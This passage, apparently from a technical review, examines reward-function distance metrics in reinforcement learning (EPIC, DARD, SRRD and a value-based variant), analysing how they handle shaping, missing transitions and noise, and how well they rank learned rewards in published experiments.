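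Attenuation explains both results, because the factor λ shrinks correlations of 1 and −1 toward 0. A single λ of 0.53, which would mean that nearly half the variance in the canonicalized values is noise, would give distances of 0.97 for the shaped copy and 1.75 for the reversed reward, fairly close to the estimates. The remaining difference could come from errors shared by the fitted value functions, which raise both correlations. If 53% of the variance were signal and 7% were shared error, the correlations would be 0.60 and −0.46.

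On the Pearson scale, the distance to the shaped copy is 0.45. In the modified Reacher, the distance to a shaped copy was 0.37 without any canonicalization. The shaping was different, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that noise in VAL can be as large as the effect VAL is supposed to remove.

The separately fitted value functions are the most likely source of the noise. Skalse and colleagues trained them on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, but drew states uniformly to compute the distance. If the buffer held only states that the random policy visits, many of the uniformly drawn states would have been unlike those used in training. The published description does not give the number of sampled transitions, training steps or seeds, so readers cannot tell from it how much the estimates would change in another run.

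The appendix describes another reward that could have been used to measure this noise, but the table of results omits it. This reward equals the true one on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. The samples contained only possible transitions, so if both rewards were evaluated on the same sample, any estimated distance above zero would have to come from errors in the value functions.

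Skalse and colleagues do not consider the inflated distances a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. That would be true if λ were the same for every candidate, but the result for the second-target reward suggests that λ varies. This reward is the true reward minus 0.2 times the fingertip's distance to the second target. If that distance, once canonicalized, is about as large as the canonicalized true reward, the two rewards have a correlation of at least 0.98 and an L2 distance of at most 0.20. The estimated correlation was 0.21, and the estimated L2 distance was 1.257.

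Noise at the level seen in the other comparisons is not enough to explain this. Dividing 0.21 by a λ between 0.46 and 0.60 gives a correlation of 0.35 to 0.46. For the true correlation to be that low, the canonicalized distance to the second target would have to be more than four times the size of the whole canonicalized true reward. That is unlikely, because the true reward already includes a similar distance as well as the action penalty. So λ was probably much lower for this candidate, around 0.2.

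With noise this uneven, a candidate with a true correlation of only 0.4 and as little noise as the shaped copy would have a measured correlation of 0.24 and rank ahead of the reward with the second target. This problem did not arise in the experiment because the four rewards were mostly very different from one another. Learned rewards compared on a benchmark are often much more similar.

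## Experiments with missing transitions

EPIC and DARD cancel shaping exactly if the program can look up the reward of any transition. It often can't when working from a log of past behavior, because the log gives rewards only for recorded transitions and there may be no reward function left to query. Nyanhongo and colleagues distinguish transitions that are missing because the log is too short from those the environment rules out, which a longer log would still lack.

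### How gaps leave shaping in the reward

EPIC computes the average reward for leaving a state by summing rewards over the N_M pairs in the averaging batch and dividing by N_M. If some of those rewards are missing from the log, a program that follows the formula literally still divides the sum of the remaining rewards by N_M, which counts each missing reward as zero.

Let v be the share of the batch for which the log has a reward for leaving s, and u the share for leaving s'. Write m(s) for the mean potential of the recorded next states after s. Potential shaping then changes the canonicalized reward by

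- γΦ(s') − Φ(s), from the reward itself,
- γu(γm(s') − Φ(s')), from the average for leaving s',
- −v(γm(s) − Φ(s)), from the average for leaving s.

Apart from a constant, the total is

γ(1 − u)Φ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s) + γ²u·m(s') − γv·m(s).

When no transitions are missing, u and v are 1 and m is the same for every state, so the total is constant and does not affect the Pearson distance. When almost all transitions are missing, u and v are near 0 and all of the shaping remains. If the agent on a 20 by 20 grid moves one cell at a time, a batch of all 1,600 state-action pairs contains only 4 moves from each cell, so u and v are 0.25% and EPIC hardly changes the reward.

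Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a world with eight states, one action and a discount of 0.5. The unshaped reward is 1 everywhere. They shaped it with random potentials of magnitude up to 20 and canonicalized the reward of one particular transition, repeating this 1,000 times. All 1,000 rewards are equivalent, so the result should be 0 every time. With no transitions missing, every result was 0. The standard deviation of the results rose to 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing. If the potentials were spread evenly over their range, the shaped reward would have a standard deviation of about 12.9 before canonicalization, so more than half of that standard deviation remained with about 77% missing. DARD and SRRD gave smaller standard deviations on the same data.

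### Building SRRD

SRRD borrows from both earlier methods. Like DARD, it treats the states that follow s separately from those that follow s', and like EPIC, it subtracts an average over the whole dataset. Let S₁ be the states that follow s' in the data, S₂ the states that follow s, S₃ all the states where recorded transitions start, and S₄ all the states where they end. The first version of the formula is

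R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)].

Shaping does not cancel here. It leaves

γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γE[Φ(S₂)] + γE[Φ(S₃)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)].

The last two terms are the same for every transition, so only the first two affect the Pearson distance.

To remove each potential, Nyanhongo and colleagues add the average reward for leaving the corresponding set of states, because shaping subtracts the potential of the state being left. But each added reward also brings in the potential of the state where it ends. These new potentials cancel in pairs if the rewards for leaving S₁ and S₄ end in the same set of states, and those for leaving S₂ and S₃ do too. The paper uses S₅, the states that follow S₁, for the first pair and S₆, the states that follow S₂, for the second. The canonicalized reward is then

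C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)] + γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)].

If every reward in these averages is available, shaping cancels exactly. If the log covers every combination of states and actions, all six sets coincide and SRRD gives the same result as EPIC and DARD, so it can improve on them only when transitions are missing.

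In the first six terms, the ending states follow the starting states in the data. According to the paper, the log should contain most of these "forward transitions". The last two terms pair states that may be far apart, but the log is certain to contain some of their rewards. S₁ is part of S₄, so the recorded transitions from S₁ to S₅ also count toward the last term. The same holds for S₂ and S₃ if S₂ excludes terminal states, since no transition starts in a terminal state.

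The forward terms can have gaps too. On an open grid, S₁ contains the four neighbors of s', and S₅ contains the nine cells that can follow them. Only 16 of the 36 pairs of cells are one step apart, so a program that divides by the number of pairs is missing more than half of the terms in this sum, however long the log is.

SRRD needs at most on the order of N_V·N_M² reward lookups, as does DARD, because several of its averages run over pairs of states and must be recomputed for each transition. With 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs, this is about a million lookups, compared with about 10,000 for EPIC. With both batches at the size Gleave and colleagues used, 32,768, SRRD could need 35 trillion.

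### The theorem on leftover shaping

The theoretical case for SRRD is the theorem mentioned earlier, which bounds the relative shaping error (the leftover shaping divided by the largest possible canonicalized reward). The upper bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute reward. The theorem applies to two rewards that differ only by shaping and have the same recorded transitions, and it assumes that the log contains nearly all forward transitions.

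The limits for EPIC, DARD and SRRD differ only because of a division in the proof. In the worst case, where all the non-forward transitions are missing, the proof divides the same limit of 2M by Z times the number of remaining terms, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. This makes EPIC's limit the highest and SRRD's the lowest. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that this order may not hold in practice.

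The proof does contain a better argument for SRRD, which disappears when it rounds the discount up to 1. Before the rounding, the worst-case limits on the leftover shaping are:

| | Formula | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | (1 + γ)M | 1.70M | 1.99M |
| DARD | (γ + γ²)M | 1.19M | 1.97M |
| SRRD | (γ² + γ³)M | 0.83M | 1.95M |

SRRD moves the leftover shaping terms further into the future, where discounting shrinks them. This helps at a discount factor of 0.7, but the advantage almost vanishes at the discount factors near 1 that are common in reinforcement learning.

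### The regret bound

The paper also adapts EPIC's regret bound. In the same notation, the regret is at most

32K·‖R_A‖₂·D/(1 − γ),

where D is now the SRRD distance. The constant is twice EPIC's because the formula has eight terms instead of four. For K = 10 and ‖R_A‖₂ = 1, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is informative only if D is below 0.00625.

The bound applies to the exact distance, with every reward available, so it does not cover the incomplete logs that SRRD is meant for. It also assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. The two distributions differ in the paper's ten-state illustration, where S₃ leaves out two terminal states and S₄ leaves out the starting state. One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It limits each average by the norm of the whole reward, because part of a list has a smaller sum of squares than the whole list. But the rest of the proof depends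 on the root mean square, which can be larger for part of a list than for the whole list.

### The coverage experiments

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the three methods on 20 by 20 versions of two environments. In Gridworld, an agent with four moves walks from a start to a goal within 200 steps. In Bouncing Balls, a ball moves in eight directions toward a target while avoiding moving obstacles, and the state includes the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each trial had three steps:

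1. Create a reward for every transition, using a polynomial with random coefficients or plain random numbers. Make a shaped copy in which the shaping is one to five times as large as the reward.
2. Record rollouts of a uniformly random policy, separately for the reward and its copy, so that the two logs may contain different transitions.
3. Canonicalize each log and compute the Pearson distance on the transitions that both contain.

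The correct distance is always 0. The number of rollouts ranged from 1 to 2,000, with 200 trials at each setting and a discount of 0.7.

In the first version of the experiment, one step in ten jumped to a random state, so a long enough log could contain any transition. SRRD's average distance approached zero at the lowest coverage. DARD generally came second and EPIC third, and both improved as coverage rose. All three generally did better than the Pearson distance without canonicalization.

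The second version had no jumps, so the agent could only move to adjacent cells. Transition coverage stayed below 10% regardless of the number of rollouts. EPIC was now almost as inaccurate as using no canonicalization, as expected from the formula for u and v. SRRD was clearly the most accurate.

The coverage percentages are hard to reconcile with the published settings. According to the paper, SRRD's lead is clearest when coverage is 20% or less, which implies that some logs covered more. But 2,000 rollouts of 200 steps contain only about 40,000 random jumps, so in Gridworld they can cover at most 6.5% of the 640,000 combinations. Without jumps, the maximum is 0.25%. Perhaps the percentages were calculated without the action, which would raise the 6.5% limit to about 26%.

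A more serious limitation is that the experiment contains only equivalent rewards, so a method that gave every pair a small distance would have done best. The paper's other main experiment, which classifies agents by their rewards, is a better check because a method must also distinguish between different rewards.

### How much error remains

A smaller test in the paper's appendix reports the distances themselves. It used a 15 by 15 grid and a reward that AIRL learned from an agent that mostly moved along the diagonal. Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two shaped samples of this reward, using four policies to collect the data. The table shows the results with 100 rollouts, averaged over 100 trials.

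| Policy that collected the data | Share of possible moves recorded | SRRD distance |
|---|---|---|
| Biased toward the left | 13% | 0.62 |
| Biased toward the top | 14% | 0.63 |
| Uniformly random | 43% | 0.60 |
| Along the diagonal | 75% | 0.56 |
| None (all possible moves used) | 100% | 0.58 |

If the samples differ only by shaping, the correct distance is 0, but the paper treats 0.58 as the benchmark and concludes that SRRD is sensitive to the policy that collects the data. A distance of 0.58 means a correlation of only 0.33 between two equivalent rewards. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70, so SRRD was the best of the three, but all three distances were far from 0.

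Recording every possible move barely helped. Nearly all the error must therefore come from the impossible transitions, which no amount of data can supply.

### Averaging only over recorded transitions

An obvious fix is to divide each sum by the number of rewards it actually contains. Nyanhongo and colleagues repeated the coverage experiments with these averages, which they call unbiased estimates. The three methods ranked in the same order as before. The new averages were generally more accurate than the original ones when coverage was low, but as coverage increased, the original ones became about as accurate.

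The new averages are unbiased estimates only of averages over the transitions that the log can contain. As shown earlier, with these averages EPIC leaves γ²m(s') − γm(s) in the reward. In a long corridor where the agent can step left or right and each cell's potential Φ is its position, the mean potential m(s) of a cell's two neighbors equals Φ(s). The leftover is therefore γ²Φ(s') − γΦ(s), which is γ times the original shaping. At γ = 0.9, EPIC with recorded averages removes only 10% of the shaping.

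Away from the ends of the corridor, SRRD also leaves 90% of the shaping, or 81% if the program drops the last two terms. DARD leaves about half. SRRD's last two terms are meant to average over starting states throughout the data, but the recorded transitions into S₆ all start near s, so the terms no longer cancel what they should.

SRRD does much better than DARD when potentials change abruptly between neighboring cells, because its leftover averages over more cells and the differences even out. If the potentials on a grid are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, shaping at γ = 0.7 has a standard deviation of 1.22. When all the forward transitions are recorded and no others, the leftover is about 0.43 for DARD and 0.2 for SRRD. The coverage experiments also used γ = 0.7, and their potentials came from the same random formulas as the rewards, so the experiments probably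 favored SRRD. Engineers more often use smooth potentials, such as the distance to a goal.

Averaging over recorded transitions also works only if states occur more than once. In a continuous environment, each exact state may appear only once in the log. The average reward for leaving s is then just R(s, a, s'), and subtracting it removes the reward itself. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore grouped similar states and actions before computing distances in their more complex environments.

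### Extending the sum

SRRD's added terms are the start of a longer series. The paper shows that each repetition of the step that turned the first version into the final one multiplies the residual by γ. It stops after one round because the sets of states come to require a lot of computation.

If the series continues forever and each average weights next states by how often they occur in the log, the terms that begin at s' add up to γV(s') and those that begin at s add up to −V(s), where V is the value function of the policy that collected the data. Apart from a constant, the result is R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s), which is VAL without averaging over next states.

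This method needs no impossible transitions. The program solves for a V where V(s) equals the mean of R + γV(s') over the recorded transitions out of s. Shaping changes this V by exactly −Φ(s), so the shaping cancels completely, even in a short log. This requires every recorded path to either continue or end in a terminal state with zero potential, so a log that cuts episodes off early would cause errors.

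The next table shows the difference in the three-room world. It compares the original reward with the shaped version used earlier (potentials of 0, 10 and 20, γ = 0.9), using a log that contains each of the six possible transitions once.

| Method | Distance (correct value: 0) |
|---|---|
| No canonicalization | 0.42 |
| EPIC, dividing by the full batch | 0.42 |
| EPIC, recorded averages | 0.44 |
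| DARD, recorded averages | 0.41 |
| SRRD, recorded averages | 0.40 |
| VAL | 0 |

Nyanhongo and colleagues left VAL out of their experiments because it relies on policy evaluation, which they consider too close to the compute-heavy training that reward distances are meant to avoid. This objection is reasonable for large environments, where VAL needs a neural network and its errors can be large. But on a 20 by 20 grid, finding V means solving 400 linear equations, which takes a fraction of a second.

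### Filling the gaps by regression

Another option is to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and neural networks in Bouncing Balls, with rewards defined only for possible moves. Linear regression was the most accurate. Using the predicted values improved all three distances for polynomial rewards, especially at higher coverage. For sinusoidal and random rewards, the distances were generally more accurate without them. Random rewards have no pattern for a regression to learn. SRRD was the most accurate of the methods with regression, which Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute to its use of fewer predicted values.

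Linear regression has another advantage that the paper does not discuss. With ordinary least squares, the prediction for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their separate predictions. If the shaping is a linear function of the features, as it is in the corridor, the predictions for the shaped reward equal those for the original reward plus the exact shaping. EPIC then removes the shaping completely, even if the regression predicts the original reward badly. Regression can therefore work well on the smooth potentials that SRRD handles poorly. Bad predictions would still distort the distance between rewards that really differ.

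### Noise that is not shaping

Learned rewards rarely differ from the true reward by shaping alone. To test the effect of other differences, Nyanhongo and colleagues added uniform random noise to polynomial rewards in the 20 by 20 Gridworld. When the noise was at most as large as the largest shaped reward, SRRD still did best, but by a smaller margin. When the noise could be five times that size, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all did about as badly as using no canonicalization.

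This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the noise makes the two rewards different, so the correct distance is no longer 0. If the shaped rewards are spread evenly over their range, the heavy noise has 25 times their variance. Even if only one of the two rewards is noisy, their correlation can be at most about 0.2, so their distance is at least 0.63. A canonicalization could bring the estimate close to 0 only by hiding that difference.

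### Later work

No independent replication of these experiments, and no successor to SRRD, appears to have been published by late 2026. Two months after the SRRD paper, Yu and colleagues discussed the distance metrics EPIC, DARD and STARC, but not SRRD. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, still uses EPIC. This is not evidence against SRRD, because EPIC's standard estimate evaluates rewards on combinations of states that no rollout contains, which is possible only when the program can query the rewards anywhere.

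## Experiments that rank learned rewards

Researchers estimate how far several learned rewards are from the true reward, train policies on each, and check whether policies trained on the closer rewards get higher returns under the true reward. They compare rewards this way because nobody knows in advance how far a learned reward should be from the true one.

### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

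In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues compared four rewards learned from synthetic data based on the true reward. They learned one by regression on reward labels, one from comparisons between five-step trajectories, and two by running AIRL on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other also depends on the action.

They estimated the distances on rollouts of a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained nine policies from scratch on each reward in the original maze, and did the same in a maze with the wall in a different place.

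| Reward | EPIC, random rollouts | EPIC, expert rollouts | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

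EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order on all three sets of rollouts, and the returns in the original maze follow that order too. A random ranking would match the order of the returns one time in 24. One in 12 is a fairer figure, because the 95% intervals for the returns of regression and preferences overlap, so either order of those two would fit the returns.

In the new maze, policies trained on the preference reward did clearly better than those trained on the regression reward, although the preference reward is farther from the true reward. They also beat policies trained on the true reward by 1.5. No policy can beat the optimal policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum by at least that much. This shortfall is larger than the 1.3 performance gap between the two learned rewards, so differences in how easily policies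 train could explain the reversal.

The state-action AIRL reward ranked last of the four by EPIC distance, and new policies trained on it from scratch failed. The policies that AIRL trains alongside its rewards would have made it look like the best of the four, since they earned −5.05 with the state-action reward and −5.43 with the state-only reward in the original maze.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions that their own policies take. The distances on expert rollouts cast doubt on this for the state-action reward. Its distance of 0.930 from the true reward implies a correlation of −0.73. Its own policy performed about as well as an expert, so it probably took similar transitions. The policy may have learned from earlier versions of the reward instead.

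ERC and NPEC rank the rewards almost as well as EPIC. ERC gives the same order as EPIC on all three sets of rollouts. NPEC swaps the two AIRL rewards on expert rollouts, where its intervals for them overlap widely. The relative sizes of the distances are much less stable than the order. Under NPEC, the ratio of the state-only AIRL distance to the preference distance is 96:1 on random rollouts and 2:1 on expert rollouts. Under ERC, the corresponding ratios are 22:1 and 3:2. Under EPIC, the ratio stays between 5:1 and 8:1.

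Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at checkpoints during reward training, using the mixture. The two closely tracked each other for all four algorithms. Regression and preference learning quickly reached low values of both, while AIRL was slower and less stable.

### How demanding the PointMaze test was

The four rewards are so far apart that estimation error is unlikely to have changed their order. If the values are roughly normal, then by the misranking formula, about 30 independent transitions per reward would keep the error rate below 1% for each neighboring pair on random rollouts. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768. The study shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but it does not test close candidates.

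Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The experiment used one finished reward per algorithm, and each AIRL reward was the best of five runs. Wulfe and colleagues later repeated the regression with the same learning settings and got a distance of 0.015 on random rollouts instead of 0.036. The 0.021 difference is about 70 times the margin of error that Gleave and colleagues reported, and almost two-thirds of the gap between regression and preferences. Some of the difference may come from other changes to the experiment. On expert rollouts, the distance was 0.034 in both studies.

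The repeat also shows that the regression reward hardly needed canonicalization. Its plain Pearson distance from the true reward was only 0.007 on random rollouts and 0.032 on expert rollouts, because it had learned from unshaped labels. PointMaze is therefore a weak test of EPIC's main feature.

### Mirage and poor choices of rollouts

Mirage, the reward with a false goal behind the wall, ranks ahead of all four learned rewards on random rollouts. On expert rollouts, its estimated distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward, both in the original maze and in the new one (−29.1).

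Yu and colleagues write that a lower EPIC distance from the true reward indicates a better reward model. Mirage shows that this holds only if the rollouts visit the places where the rewards differ. The mixture's rollouts visit them because the expert's steps take the agent around the wall and the random steps then lead it away from the goal.

Even with the mixture, Mirage has a slightly smaller distance (0.397) than the state-only AIRL reward (0.404), although policies trained on the AIRL reward did better in both mazes. The two intervals overlap. The misranking is clearer with ERC, which gives 0.166 for Mirage and 0.240 for the AIRL reward. NPEC ranks the two correctly, but its intervals also overlap.

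Rollouts from a policy trained on Mirage would reliably reach the false goal. Collecting them would require training a policy, which reward distances are meant to avoid, though one training run per candidate might be worthwhile when a mistake could have serious consequences.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor sources of transitions:

| Reward | Shuffled random rollouts | Gaussian noise | Small square without the goal | Policy that goes to the wrong corner |
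|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The first two sources contain impossible transitions, because they draw states and next states independently. These sources bring the distances closer together but leave the order of the learned rewards unchanged. The small square moves regression from first to third among the learned rewards, and the wrong-corner policy swaps the two AIRL rewards. The paper's text mentions only one of these changes in EPIC's ranking, but its figures show both. Mirage ranks first in every column.

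### Learned rewards on impossible transitions

Wulfe and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the regression rewards learned from a shaped version of the true reward, so removing shaping was essential. They used the bouncing-balls environment and the modified Reacher, with three learned rewards in each:

- regression on transitions from rollouts
- regression on shuffled transitions, which pair states with random actions and next states, as EPIC's averages do
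- preference learning from synthetic comparisons

They repeated the whole process with five seeds, including data collection, reward learning and policy training, so their standard errors include the variation between training runs that the PointMaze intervals leave out. The table gives each distance from the true reward on random rollouts, then on expert rollouts.

| Environment and reward | EPIC | DARD | DARD with a learned transition model | Return |
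|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, shuffled regression | 0.014 / 0.006 | 0.012 / 0.010 | 0.012 / 0.010 | 11.9 |
| Balls, regression | 0.690 / 0.613 | 0.028 / 0.013 | 0.029 / 0.013 | 12.0 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.697 / 0.650 | 0.110 / 0.060 | 0.108 / 0.059 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, shuffled regression | 0.027 / 0.061 | 0.031 / 0.130 | 0.030 / 0.100 | 80.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 / 0.175 | 0.050 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.143 | 82.3 |
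| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 / 0.170 | 0.064 / 0.251 | 0.063 / 0.210 | 32.8 |

With the balls, the EPIC distance between the ordinary regression reward and the true reward is almost as large as for unrelated rewards, yet policies trained on the regression reward did as well as policies trained on the shaped true reward. The distance is large because EPIC queries impossible transitions. The shuffled regression reward, which was trained on such transitions, has an EPIC distance close to zero. Training on shuffled transitions is rarely practical, because someone would have to supply correct rewards for events that cannot happen.

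Wulfe and colleagues deliberately chose input features for the balls experiment that would make the learned rewards unreliable on impossible transitions. In Reacher, the network received only the state, action and next state, so the Reacher result is more relevant to ordinary practice. EPIC ranks the reward learned from preferences ahead of the one learned by regression on both kinds of Reacher rollouts, although policies trained on the preference reward performed far worse.

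The evidence for this misranking is weak. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two rewards is 1.5 standard errors on random rollouts and 0.6 on expert rollouts, so another five seeds might reverse the order. It is safer to conclude that EPIC did not distinguish the two rewards. Larger batches would not have helped, because a comparison batch of 32,768 independent transitions would contribute an error of only about 0.001 per run, while the reported standard errors of the five-run averages are between 0.004 and 0.011.

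DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, with gaps of 4.8 standard errors on random rollouts and 3.6 on expert rollouts. Plain Pearson distance also ranks them correctly on expert rollouts, at 0.112 for the regression reward and 0.136 for the preference reward, but it cannot distinguish them on random rollouts.

DARD's cross term still uses slightly impossible transitions, and Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these hurt its performance in Reacher. There, the DARD distance to the true reward is larger for the ordinary regression reward than for the shuffled one, though their returns do not differ significantly.

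The learned transition model changed the distances very little, except in Reacher on expert rollouts, where it lowered all three candidates' distances by 0.03 to 0.04. The expert keeps the robot's fingertip near the goal, where the reward depends mostly on whether the fingertip is close enough to earn the bonus. The model predicted movements that were too large, which often put the fingertip clearly outside the bonus zone, where the rewards are easier to learn. The candidates' order stayed the same because their distances fell by similar amounts.

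DARD's advantage in ranking realistic candidates comes from one pair of learned rewards in each environment. Policy returns also partly reflect how easy a reward is to train on. In the Bouncing Balls environment, policies trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6, lower than policies trained on any of the learned rewards.

### Further tests of DARD

A larger experiment used 128 hand-built rewards in Reacher. Each was a randomly weighted sum of the distance to the goal, the size of the action and a bonus for reaching the goal. Rewards with a small DARD distance generally trained policies with high true returns. Much of this pattern comes from the sign of the goal bonus, since a negative bonus trains the arm to avoid the goal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DARD separates good rewards from bad ones than that it orders the good ones correctly.

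Some rewards had a small distance but a low return. These were mostly sparse rewards on which training was slow, and earlier experiments suggested that longer training would have succeeded. When distance was measured on random rollouts, some rewards had a large distance but a high return. They hardly penalized large actions, so the arm moved violently for a few steps and then stayed still at the goal. Random rollouts contain many large actions, so the weak penalty affected the distance more than it affected the final behavior.

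Wulfe and colleagues also measured sampling error directly, by drawing 100 datasets of each size from a larger pool. DARD's estimates varied less than EPIC's for the ordinary regression reward, but more for the shuffled one. A metric is therefore more precise when it is computed on the kind of transitions the reward was trained on. In the environment with the balls, small random samples often contained no reward, which left the distances undefined, so the researchers used expert rollouts for this test.

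The PointMaze results show DARD's weakness on smooth rewards. When the regression experiment was repeated there, DARD gave distances of 0.195 on random rollouts and 0.480 on expert rollouts, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. Making each time step five times longer, so that neighboring transitions had more distinct rewards, lowered the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048. A researcher who used DARD to rank a smooth reward against a less smooth one could easily get the order wrong.

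### Classifying agents by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested distances by using them to identify agents. They divided each agent's trajectories into sets and obtained a reward sample from each set, either with a fixed scoring rule or with one of three inverse reinforcement learning methods: maximum entropy, AIRL and preferential-trajectory IRL (PTIRL). A nearest-neighbor classifier then assigned each test sample to the agent most common among the closest training samples. They used 70% of the samples for training and repeated the test 200 times.

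The seven domains were Gridworld, Bouncing Balls, a battle between drone swarms, StarCraft II, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, robot manipulation and hospital records. Each had four kinds of reward, making 28 cases. The next table gives the published accuracies, averaged over the domains.

| Reward | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rule | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
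| Maximum entropy | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| AIRL | 71.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| PTIRL | 69.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 cases. In one-sided tests at the 5% level, it was significantly better than EPIC in 22 cases and significantly better than DARD in 24. Chance alone would produce one or two such results per 28 tests, so the overall advantage is real for these datasets. If the 200 repeats only reshuffled the same reward samples, some individual results are less certain than the test results indicate.

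Accuracy in this task is weaker evidence than a ranking by regret, because the task is to identify agents rather than judge their rewards, and two agents may want the same thing but differ in skill. In Montezuma's Revenge, the three classes are novice, moderate and expert human players, divided by game score. A good reward distance should be small between players who all want a high score, but a small distance makes the classes harder to tell apart and so lowers accuracy.

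The problem is worse with fixed scoring rules. In StarCraft II, the reward is the game's own score, which is the same function for every agent. The correct distance between any two agents' rewards is therefore zero, and a perfect reward distance would classify agents no better than chance. SRRD's accuracy of 76.5% must come from differences in the recorded transitions, which are a source of error when the aim is to compare reward functions. SRRD's average lead over EPIC is largest with the fixed scoring rules, at 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the inferred rewards.

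The inferred rewards provide better evidence, since they can really differ between agents. But Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't train policies on them or measure their distance from a true reward. They also chose the discount that gave the best classification accuracy on the training data, which someone trying to find the best reward without labels couldn't do.

### Choosing a skill by its estimated distance

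*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) also uses a distance between rewards, in this case to choose what a robot does. The robot first practices many skills without being given a task. One policy produces all of them, and a list of numbers, z, selects which one it performs. During practice, a second network scores how well each transition fits a given z, and this score is the reward for that skill.

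Given a task, the method searches for the z whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. It draws states at random within the rough limits of the workspace, using 1,024 for the canonicalizing averages. The search takes no steps in the environment but requires access to the task's reward function. The table gives the chosen skill's return before any further training, averaged over three seeds.

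| Selection method | Reaching a target | Pushing a block | Flipping a light switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, repeated search around the best skills | 95.9 | 80.2 | 182 |
| Rollouts, repeated search around the best skills | 87.8 | 75.4 | 208 |
| Rollouts of 10 random skills | 85.0 | 74.3 | 190 |
| Rollouts of 10 evenly spaced skills | 97.3 | 72.1 | 141 |
| One random skill | 16.7 | 51.5 | 54 |

This is closer to a ranking by regret than agent classification is, because the result is the true return of the selected candidate. EPIC did about as well as rolling out the skills, and far better than picking one at random. In a further pushing test with four lengths of z, rollouts of ten random skills had higher average returns than EPIC at three lengths, though one of those differences was within the margin of error.

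In another test, replacing EPIC with the L1 or L2 distance lowered the return from 21.0 to 8.7 and 7.9, respectively, so removing shaping and scale mattered. Adeniji and colleagues also tried a poor source of states, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Using it for the averages lowered the return from 20.3 to 16.3. Using it for the comparison lowered the return from about 21 to 5.9 or 2.9, depending on how they drew the states for the averages. They call the method fairly robust to these choices, but the last two results are at least as bad as those from the L1 and L2 distances.

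Sparse rewards also caused problems here. On a square with sides of length 1, EPIC distances carried almost no information when the reward covered a circle of radius 0.03 around the goal, but they became useful at a radius of 0.07. A batch of 1,024 random points would include about three in the smaller circle, which covers 0.28% of the square, and about 16 in the larger one.

### Other uses on learned rewards

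McKinney and colleagues used EPIC to track the distance between a learned reward and the true one during a preference-learning run in a small room, where the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the far corner. The distance began to rise after 400,000 steps, so further training made the learned reward worse. Measuring this distance can therefore help researchers decide when to stop training a reward, at least on a benchmark where the true reward is known.

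*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) used EPIC to compare several inverse reinforcement learning methods. The scores improved with more demonstrations, as they should. In one comparison, a method's score was far from the others, which the paper attributes to EPIC distinguishing between rewards that lead to similar optimal policies. This is a drawback for someone who needs only one good policy in a fixed environment, but it is useful for someone who expects the environment to change, because the rewards may then lead to different behavior.

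Estimation is simpler when both rewards depend only on the next state. Canonicalization then subtracts a constant, so EPIC equals the plain Pearson distance. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The true rewards were 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The paper states that the quality of the resulting policy depends entirely on the correlation between the rewards. This claim is too strong, because the correlation also depends on how often the sampled states include the goal.

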